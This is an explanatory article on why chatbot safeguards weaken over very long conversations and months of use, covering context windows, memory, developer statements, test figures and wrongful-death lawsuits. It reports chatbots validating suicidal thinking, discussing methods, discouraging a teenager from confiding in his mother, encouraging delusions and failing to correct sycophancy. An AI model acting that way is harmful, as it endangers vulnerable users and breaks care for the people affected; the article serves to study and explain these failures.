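# Decline of chatbot safety behavior across very long conversations and months of use

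## What does it mean for a chatbot's safety behavior to decline?

A chatbot's safety behavior is how it responds when a conversation turns to something dangerous, such as suicide, a threat against another person or a delusion. That behavior declines when the chatbot responds properly at first but less reliably after hundreds of messages or months of contact with the same person. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the standard example, in which ChatGPT gives a crisis hotline number to a user who mentions suicidal intent, as the company intends, but many messages later may give an answer that breaks the company's own safety rules.

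A chatbot's safety behavior declines, in the strict sense, when its safe-response rate (the share of replies at a given point in the conversation that graders mark as safe) is lower late in a conversation than early on, such as at message 300 compared with message 3. OpenAI's statement is about reliability, so it is a claim of this kind, though the company gave no figures for it. One bad reply late in a conversation does not establish a decline, because chatbots choose their words partly by chance and the same conversation can produce a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. If a chatbot has a constant 1% chance of replying unsafely to each dangerous message, someone who sends it 200 such messages has about an 87% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, and it may well come late.

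### How a chat works

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which the developer adjusts during training and then freezes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses an easily missed point, that models in public use learn nothing from their conversations with users. A company may later train on stored chats, but that produces a new set of weights and doesn't change the chat in progress.

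The model can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes ago only because the software around it resends the old messages. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", and explains that developers create a conversation by including the earlier messages in each new request. Developers can also let OpenAI store the history, but the company still bills all the earlier text as input every time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide to the Claude models, describes the same process, in which the input for each reply is the previous history plus the new message, and the reply becomes part of the next input.

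The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. It includes the conversation, standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), any documents the user has attached and any notes from earlier chats. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every message is 100 tokens long, the model reads 100 tokens of conversation before its first reply and 39,900 before its 200th, about half of which it wrote itself.

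This limits where a decline can come from. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on software agents, states that if the weights stay fixed, "all adaptation must come from the input". If a model handles the same disclosure less safely at message 300 than at message 3, and chance is not the explanation, then something has changed either in the context or in the system around the model, such as a filter, a summary of old messages or the choice of model.

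An experiment on reasoning tasks makes it plausible that a conversation can change a model's behavior without changing the model itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on 48 tasks each. It compared their success on the last step with the dialogue history in the context and with a fresh prompt instead, using the same weights both times. In 34 pairings of model and task, the model succeeded only with the fresh prompt, and in 5 it succeeded only with the history. One model, Mistral-7B, tended to keep treating the task as missing information when its own earlier replies were in the context, but answered when given the fresh prompt. The experiment did not measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies.

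### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is anything meant to keep replies safe, and a commercial chatbot has several. The first is safety training, which changes the model's weights. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which is the 988 crisis line in the United States and the Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

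OpenAI uses classifiers, programs separate from the model that sort text into categories, to block replies that go against the safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI found that when classifiers failed to block something they should have, they had usually rated the content as less serious than it was. ChatGPT also has product features such as a reminder to take a break during very long sessions. Human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, and they can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. OpenAI still combined training with outside safeguards in December 2026, when its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.6 as having protections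 trained into the model alongside real-time checks and monitoring.

These layers can fail separately, so saying that "the chatbot" got worse can be ambiguous. The model's replies may deteriorate without the user noticing, because a classifier catches the bad ones. A classifier that checks one reply at a time may also pass an answer that looks harmless by itself but is dangerous given what the user wrote an hour earlier. Testing the bare model through the developer API therefore measures something different from reading transcripts of the finished product, and the results may differ.

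### When the history no longer fits

The model can reread the whole history only if it fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one request. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a window of 27,000 tokens for the free version of ChatGPT in June 2026. That left about 12 pages for the user's own text, because the system's instructions, memories and internal processing share the window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists windows of up to a million tokens and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

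Companies handle a full context window in different ways. Some software drops the oldest text. *Context Length*, a guide from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a model that can handle 2,000 words. Once the chat reaches 2,100, the model no longer has access to the first 100, and the guide says ChatGPT does not alert the user. Anthropic's paid plans instead summarize earlier messages when a chat nears the limit, which lets most conversations continue indefinitely. In Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, raised a concern about which facts go into the summary. A mention of suicide in the fifth message might be reduced to half a sentence or left out. A third approach is to end the conversation. In *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit*,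 a thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote a notice saying that the conversation has reached its maximum length and that they can continue in a new chat.

A chatbot's memory feature determines what carries over into a new chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares memory to a file attachment rather than to learning. The company stores notes about the user in a separate database, which the model can consult. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. From April 2024 it saved individual notes, mostly when the user asked it to. From April 2025 it could also draw on past chats, and in 2026 OpenAI moved to a summary that a background process keeps up to date. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory is not designed to retain every detail of every conversation, and users can turn it off.

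Ordinary memory exists to personalize replies, and a system that reliably recalls a user's camera may still miss what the user said about wanting to die. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced a separate mechanism. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Turning memory off does not disable limited safety uses like this.

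### Four kinds of change over time

Reports of chatbots going wrong over time often fail to distinguish between four things that have different causes and require different evidence. The examples here are invented.

**Within-conversation decline** means that safeguards work less reliably late in a conversation than early in it. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her heart medication, and it urges her to phone her doctor. Some 250 messages later in the same chat, she mentions this again in nearly the same words, and the chatbot congratulates her on trusting her instincts. The model's weights are the same, but its context is much longer. OpenAI's hotline example follows this pattern, which can only be detected by comparing replies to similar messages early and late in the conversation.

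In a **cross-conversation failure**, the chatbot misses or ignores a warning sign that the user gave in an earlier conversation. For example, a man writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and the chatbot responds well. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks what time the colleague's office closes, and the chatbot looks it up for him. Its safeguards haven't weakened since Monday, but it has no access to the first chat, so the question looks ordinary. This can happen even if both chats are only five messages long.

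Sometimes the **user changes over months**. Suppose a student starts using a chatbot for homework in September. By March she talks to it every night, has stopped seeing her friends and asks it whether she should leave university. A grader who read each reply separately might find the March replies as careful as the September ones. But she now relies on the chatbot far more, and warm encouragement that did no harm in the autumn may be helping to keep her away from other people. The stakes have risen even though the chatbot's safety behavior hasn't declined, and only a study that follows people over time can detect that change.

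Finally, safety behavior can decline because of a **change in the product**. Suppose a man has told the same companion chatbot for a year that his neighbors are spying on him, and it has always gently questioned the idea. Then the company replaces the model, and the new one agrees with him. To him, the chatbot seems to have slowly come round to his view, but the change was caused by the new model and not by how long he had been using the chatbot.

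Such replacements are frequent, and they can also be improvements. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it cut undesirable responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. A model can also change while keeping its name. In 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, in part so that it would offer a correction when simply agreeing with the user would not be useful. The model can also change during a conversation, because ChatGPT may switch to a different one when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. Anyone who compares earlier and later replies without recording which model wrote each one can mistake these changes for the effect of a long chat.

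Someone who uses a chatbot for a year may encounter all four, and product design partly determines where one ends and another begins. For example, if the service ends a chat at its maximum length and the user continues in a new one, the chatbot may lose access to an early warning from the first chat, so a problem within one long conversation becomes a problem of memory between two.

### What counts as long

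"Long" also has at least four meanings: the number of messages, the number of tokens in the context, the hours spent in one sitting, and the months since the user's first conversation. These can vary independently, as three made-up users show.

| User | Messages in total | Tokens of conversation before the last reply | Longest sitting | First to last message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades short messages with a chatbot through one night | 400 | about 16,000 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
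| Pastes ten long documents into one chat | 20 | about 85,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Opens a new chat every day for a brief talk | 2,400 | about 1,000, plus any memory notes | 10 minutes | 8 months |

The daily user has by far the longest history, whether measured in messages or months, but the model never has more than a page or two of conversation in its context. The person pasting documents barely talks to the chatbot but fills the largest context. The night of short messages would fit in the context window of free ChatGPT as of June 2026. That night has 400 turns if each user message and each chatbot reply counts as one turn, but 200 for researchers who count a message and its reply together.

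The safeguards also respond to different measures of length. A break reminder appears after a long session, while trimming and summarizing begin when the conversation's token count nears the limit of the context window. Neither would affect someone who has a short chat every day. For that user, any decline would depend on what carries over from one chat to the next.

Real cases can be long by several measures at once. Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) analyzes the ChatGPT transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions of saving the world ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month. The transcripts contain more than a million words, which is more than the seven Harry Potter books combined, and even more tokens. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens, the size OpenAI gives for one version of GPT-4o, could process only about a tenth of that text at a time. The full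 transcript is therefore much longer than the text such a model could use to write any one reply.

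## What have developers said about long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI made the best-known admission that safeguards weaken in long chats, but Microsoft had described a related problem in February 2023, while testing a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit "our designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

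Microsoft soon capped chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, with each exchange consisting of a question and its reply. Users also had to clear the context after each session. The caps had little effect on most users, because most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft's posts described strange and unhelpful replies, not replies to people in danger. They are early evidence that a chatbot's behavior can drift as a conversation gets longer, but they don't show that its safeguards failed.

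### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI published its statement on 26 August 2025, just after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a spokesperson repeated the statement's main point almost word for word the next day.

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Since a chat doesn't change the model's weights, this must mean that the training has less influence on the replies. OpenAI did not say which parts degrade. In its hotline example, the later answer "goes against our safeguards", which could mean anything from a missing referral to instructions for self-harm. The company also said it had "learned over time" about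 the problem, so it knew before August, but it did not say when it first learned of it.

OpenAI gave no failure rates and named no model version. The only length it mentioned was "many messages over a long period of time". Its wording would be true whether the rate of safe responses fell from 99.9% to 99% over a long chat or from 99% to 60%. The missing version matters because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model that same month.

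Under a separate heading, OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had underrated the severity of some content and said it was adjusting the thresholds at which they block a reply. It did not connect these errors with conversation length, and a classifier can make the same mistake on a first message. But the two weaknesses could compound each other, because if the model gives more bad replies late in a chat, the classifier has more to catch at that point.

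OpenAI was also researching how to keep ChatGPT's behavior safe across several conversations, so that it would still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. This implied that ChatGPT could not yet do so reliably.

OpenAI returned to the subject with a different claim in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence. It said that a message may look harmless alone while a pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, suggests something worse. Such scattered warning signs would be hard to spot even if the safeguards worked as well at message 300 as at message 3. When OpenAI introduced its safety summaries in May 2026, it reported percentage improvements but not the starting rates.

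### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI published its first figures on long conversations on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The post describes an update to GPT-5 and compares it with the 15 August version. The company wrote new long test conversations based on real situations, choosing ones in which a model was more likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them.

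According to a chart caption, these conversations contained requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and the October version's safety "holds up better over long conversations". The comparison is presumably with the August version, which would mean that the August version's safety held up less well. This admission is more specific than anything in the August statement because it concerns a particular model and kind of request.

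The 95% figure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's text does not give the number or length of the conversations, or specify whether "reliability" is the share of safe replies or the share of conversations without an unsafe one. These two measures can differ greatly. If each reply to a dangerous request has a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, someone who makes 14 such requests has about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

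OpenAI also ran three larger tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and used automated graders to check whether replies followed its written guidelines. The October version scored 91% on self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI did not break down the scores by conversation length, so they show that the model improved but not whether it still got worse as a chat went on. The table lists these scores beside OpenAI's estimates for real use. The fourth column is calculated from the scores.

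| Topic of the test | August version | October version | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI picked the test cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average use. A score of 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling three quarters of its conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 100 of 10,000 conversations about suicide, a failure rate of 1%. A tester who collects those 100 failures and adds 100 conversations that went well will measure a failure rate of 50%.

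This way of choosing cases also makes the newer model look better by comparison. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally, so the old version was bound to score badly. Some of its failures might not have recurred if OpenAI had run it again, since replies depend partly on chance. The table fits this explanation. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the two topics whose tests the addendum marks as new, failures fell further on the tests than in OpenAI's estimates for real use.

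Because most people who use ChatGPT are not in crisis, a low average failure rate across ordinary use can understate the risk to someone who has been discussing suicide for 200 messages. A hard test may be closer to that person's situation. In November 2025 OpenAI described its offline tests as near a "worst case", typically using very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models.

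OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company cautioned that these estimates could change significantly, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect, and because a system that catches most of them will also flag some harmless ones. The figures count users who showed these signs, regardless of how ChatGPT replied or how long the conversation was, so multiplying 0.15% by the 5% failure rate on the long-conversation test would not give the share of users who received unsafe replies.

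Grading is uncertain too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians still found 52% fewer undesired answers on self-harm and suicide from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and their disagreement doesn't cancel a difference that large. But the disagreement does mean that a compliance score reflects OpenAI's own guidelines, and some clinicians would probably object to replies that passed.

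### What Anthropic has acknowledged

Anthropic's plainest acknowledgment of the problem is in the system prompts, or standing instructions, that it published for two of its models in autumn 2025. They included the statement that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". "Forget" is a loose word here, since the model receives the system prompt again with every request. To counter the problem, the company can also attach a set of reminders to the end of a user's message, which puts guidance next to the newest text.

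The mechanism was still in use in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Prompts* described it as a way to help Claude remember its instructions. The same prompt tells Claude to watch for mental health problems that "might only become clear as a conversation develops". Anthropic evidently considers the problem real enough to build a mechanism for it, but the prompt includes no data on how often the instructions lose their effect.

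In December 2025, Anthropic published some measurements in a post on protecting users' wellbeing. It tested its models on suicide and self-harm in three ways. The first test used single messages, and the column below covers only those with a clear risk. The second used conversations of several turns. The third used real conversations that users had shared through Anthropic's feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly. Newer models had to continue these conversations from the middle. A model in this position reads the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving.

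| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages | Appropriate in multi-turn scenarios | Appropriate when continuing real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1's 41-point drop may not be due to conversation length alone, because the tests differ in other ways. In the multi-turn scenarios, Anthropic also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so a reply could fall short without being dangerous. Opus 4.5 did better when continuing troubled conversations than in the multi-turn scenarios, although Anthropic calls continuing them the harder test. Anthropic did not say how long the conversations were, and it ran the tests without the system prompt, so the results describe the model alone rather than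 the product people use.

In Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 score almost the same on single messages, but they are 30 points apart in multi-turn scenarios and 55 points apart when continuing real conversations. Whatever the cause, a model can score 97% on single messages and still do badly when the conversation has earlier messages.

The models did much worse at correcting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic tested them on a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic thinks these results reflect a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

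### Google, Character.AI and Meta

Google's public statements are less forthcoming. Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) reports that the family of a man who died by suicide after conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, filed a wrongful-death suit around March 2026. Google responded in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but "are not perfect", and that Gemini had said it was an AI and had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. The statement doesn't mention conversation length. Repeated referrals don't rule out a decline in safety behavior, since a chatbot can give a hotline number and still write something harmful a few messages later.

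In April 2026 Google changed how Gemini handles a crisis. Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) wrote in *An update on our mental health work* that once Gemini detects a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, an option to contact a hotline stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. This could help in a long chat because the option remains even if Gemini's later replies get worse, but Gemini must first detect the crisis. The executives also wrote that Google had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, but did not say whether that training remains effective over hundreds of messages.

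Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, took a much stronger step and gave a different reason. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) quotes the company as citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern is about how months of use affect a person, rather than whether safeguards weaken.

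Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, made the same point to TIME, saying that the "longitudinal impact" of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or was not fully understood. In a Mashable interview reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), he denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns. He mentioned decline within a conversation only by citing OpenAI's admission that long chats can become unpredictable. He offered no data from Character.AI, whose users average 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform.

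Meta announced parental controls in the same period. Nolan describes features that let parents block their children's chats with AI characters and see summaries of the topics they discuss. Neither feature limits how long a chat can run. It is unclear whether Meta or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has publicly addressed the effect of long conversations on safeguards.

### Why the admissions can't be turned into a rate

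OpenAI's admission is credible because a company that has just been sued over months of conversations gains little by volunteering that its safeguards weaken in long ones. Anthropic's reminders also suggest that long conversations are a problem. Measuring the size of the problem would require safe-response rates for a named model at several stated lengths, with comparable warning signs at each length, and a count of how many people in distress have conversations that long. OpenAI's long-conversation test comes closest to supplying the rates, but it covers only requests for self-harm instructions, and OpenAI did not release the conversations with its results. The company's 0.15% figure counts people in distress but does not show how many of them were in long chats.

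## What do the lawsuits say happened over weeks and months?

Unlike the developers' statements, the lawsuits quote conversations at length, but they contain little evidence of how often safety behavior declines. By December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI were before one judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and nine states had sued the company separately. The accounts below are allegations, mostly from plaintiffs and their lawyers, and the companies have contested them.

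### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Her lawyers argued that the company had few if any ways to protect him, or to tell an adult how often he talked to the chatbot and about what. Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) adds her claim that the chatbot was designed mainly for sexual roleplay but presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist.

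These allegations describe a boy whose attachment grew and a product that lacked protections, not protections that worked at first and then weakened. A chatbot that treated his first message and his thousandth the same way could still have done this kind of harm.

Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, that it provided a service, not a product, and that it owed the boy no legal duty, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Google responded that it had not created, designed or managed the app.

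In May 2025 Judge Conway let nearly all of the case go ahead. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The ruling did not establish what happened, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling also kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product, which Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law considered especially notable. Interpretations of the ruling differ on whether the chatbot legally counts as a product, and a lawyers' article on Mondaq treats the question as still open when the case ended.

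Garcia's case ended without a trial. She had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms, and were agreed "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlements neither confirm nor refute the allegations.

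### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and amended their complaint that autumn. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, covers about seven months, from September 2024, when Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for homework, to his death on 11 April 2025.

| Period | Adam's use, according to his parents | What they allege about ChatGPT's replies |
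|---|---|---|
| September to November 2024 | Schoolwork, hobbies, university plans | Friendly, useful and constantly validating |
| December 2024 | Under an hour a day; 2 to 3 messages a week flagged for self-harm | Treated the thought of suicide as an understandable source of comfort |
| January 2025 | A few dozen chats a day | Began discussing suicide methods |
| March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day on average, often past 2 a.m. | Suggested seeking help, but also advised him not to open up to his mother |
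| April 2025 | More than 300 messages a day; over 20 a week flagged | Offered to help him write a farewell letter |

The complaint also puts the peak at more than 650 messages a day. The two figures are consistent if the roughly 300 counts only Adam's messages and the 650 includes ChatGPT's replies.

The number of messages that OpenAI's software flagged rose roughly eightfold between December and April, which the Raines present as an unmistakable escalation. But Adam's use also grew, perhaps tenfold between January and April, so the share of messages flagged may hardly have changed. The danger still grew with the number of messages, whether or not individual replies got worse.

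The Raines' account doesn't show a smooth decline either. The December reply they object to came soon after Adam began confiding in ChatGPT about suicide. In March, when he wrote repeatedly that he was going to end his life that night, ChatGPT gently suggested each time that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. Later that month it resisted a question about a method and offered crisis resources, but answered after one more message from him. On 27 March it warned him that he was in medical danger, and a few hours later that day it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. A grader might pass the warning, but none would pass the reply about his mother. The family's lawyers chose the excerpts, so this alternation may or may not be typical of the whole record.

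Some of the alleged failures lie outside the model. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. But according to the complaint, it gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analyzed entire conversations and would then have seen the pattern. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", while the model was instructed to assume good intentions each time. If so, the failure was partly that ChatGPT did not act on information from earlier conversations.

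### Did OpenAI loosen the rules?

The amended complaint's central charge is that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. For conversations about mental health, the Model Spec called for giving people space to feel heard, encouraging them to seek support and providing crisis resources. It also said the model should not "change or quit the conversation".

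A revision on 12 February 2025 left suicide and self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered them in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. Adam died about eight weeks later. His parents argue that the instructions contradicted each other by requiring the model to keep talking about self-harm and also to avoid reinforcing it.

The documents support part of this argument. An instruction never to leave the conversation does rule out one simple safety measure, ending the conversation. But the Raines read the 2022 guidelines as banning any discussion of suicide, and the guidelines defined self-harm content more narrowly, as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The February 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, it broke both the 2022 and the 2025 rules.

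By the family's own account, the discussion of methods began in January 2025, so the February revision cannot have started it. The May 2024 change could have contributed, since it came before Adam was a regular user. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, so publishing a new version need not change ChatGPT's replies on the same day. To link the February revision to the later rise in Adam's use, the Raines would need to show when OpenAI changed the model itself.

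If the charge is right, the product itself changed. The same weakened rules would have applied to someone who first opened ChatGPT in March 2025 and someone who had been using it for months.

### OpenAI's answer, and the two sets of counts

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts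 under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what would become public.

Both sides largely accept that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts. The amended complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI treats this history as evidence that something else caused his death, while his parents see it as one reason ChatGPT should have been more careful.

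OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid discussing self-harm, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuits Over ChatGPT’s Safety Failures*, an online summary of an Ars Technica report. The argument may matter to a court deciding who is responsible, but it has little bearing on whether the safeguards worked, since OpenAI designed them for such conversations.

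The competing counts are hard to interpret. The Raines report that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI reports more than 100 referrals to help. Both can be true, because a referral to a suicide hotline is also a mention of suicide. If 100 referrals each used the word once, they would make up about 8% of ChatGPT's mentions. The count of 1,275 would also include warnings, expressions of concern and harmful remarks without distinguishing between them. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, which would raise the ratio even if all the replies were good.

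OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show how many were needed. If all 377 flagged messages came from Adam and 100 of them each received a referral, the other 277 would have received none. Both sides could also cite the same reply in their favor, since the complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to an answer that went on to give detailed information about a method.

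Neither total is broken down by date. If most of the referrals came in December and January and few in April, when the warning signs were more frequent, that would be evidence of decline. If ChatGPT referred him to help after the same share of warning signs throughout, there would be no decline in referrals. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities, but the full transcripts could show which is correct.

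### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four are about people who died by suicide, and three were brought by people who survived. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped these cases with others. It appears alongside a motion in which the plaintiffs' lawyers summarized them.

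Allan Brooks, 48, sued OpenAI over delusions after a nearly month-long exchange with ChatGPT, which Steven Adler analyzed. His suit, which does not involve a death, claims "AI-related delusional disorder" and accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. His case poses a different problem for safeguards than Raine's. A model can refuse a request for a suicide method and a classifier can block it, but a delusional spiral may include no such request. The harm can come from hundreds of agreeable replies that would each look harmless to a grader.

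Jacob Irwin, 30, and Hannah Madden, 32, also survived. Both allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of such cases by the law firm McGuireWoods. Their claim is therefore partly about a change in the product. To support their negligence claims, all four families who lost someone allege that OpenAI violated California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. The Shamblins also allege a violation of the state's manslaughter law, which makes their suit the most severe in legal terms. In late November, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing new legal filings to understand the details.

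According to the plaintiffs' motion, the seven suits and Raine's all involve GPT-4o, and all the deaths and other harms occurred in or after April 2025. This suggests that something about GPT-4o mattered, because if long conversations were enough to wear down any chatbot's safeguards, one might expect the cases to involve more models and span more years. OpenAI has itself acknowledged, in a passage that the Raines quote, that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But the pattern is weak evidence, because the two organizations picked cases similar enough for one court to handle together, and publicity about the Raine suit may have brought in families with similar stories.

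### New private suits in 2026

One of the later suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to Focal News's account of the complaint, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas he had not asked about. He began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026 and died in April. The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and on 22 April helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died.

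He had used ChatGPT for about three years, but only around four weeks passed between his first reported suicidal remarks and his death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family's account is accurate, the improvements OpenAI reported in October 2025 did not prevent such replies six months later.

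The Habib suit was one of four that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed on 14 October 2026. In July, a man with bipolar disorder had sued over his suicide attempt, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

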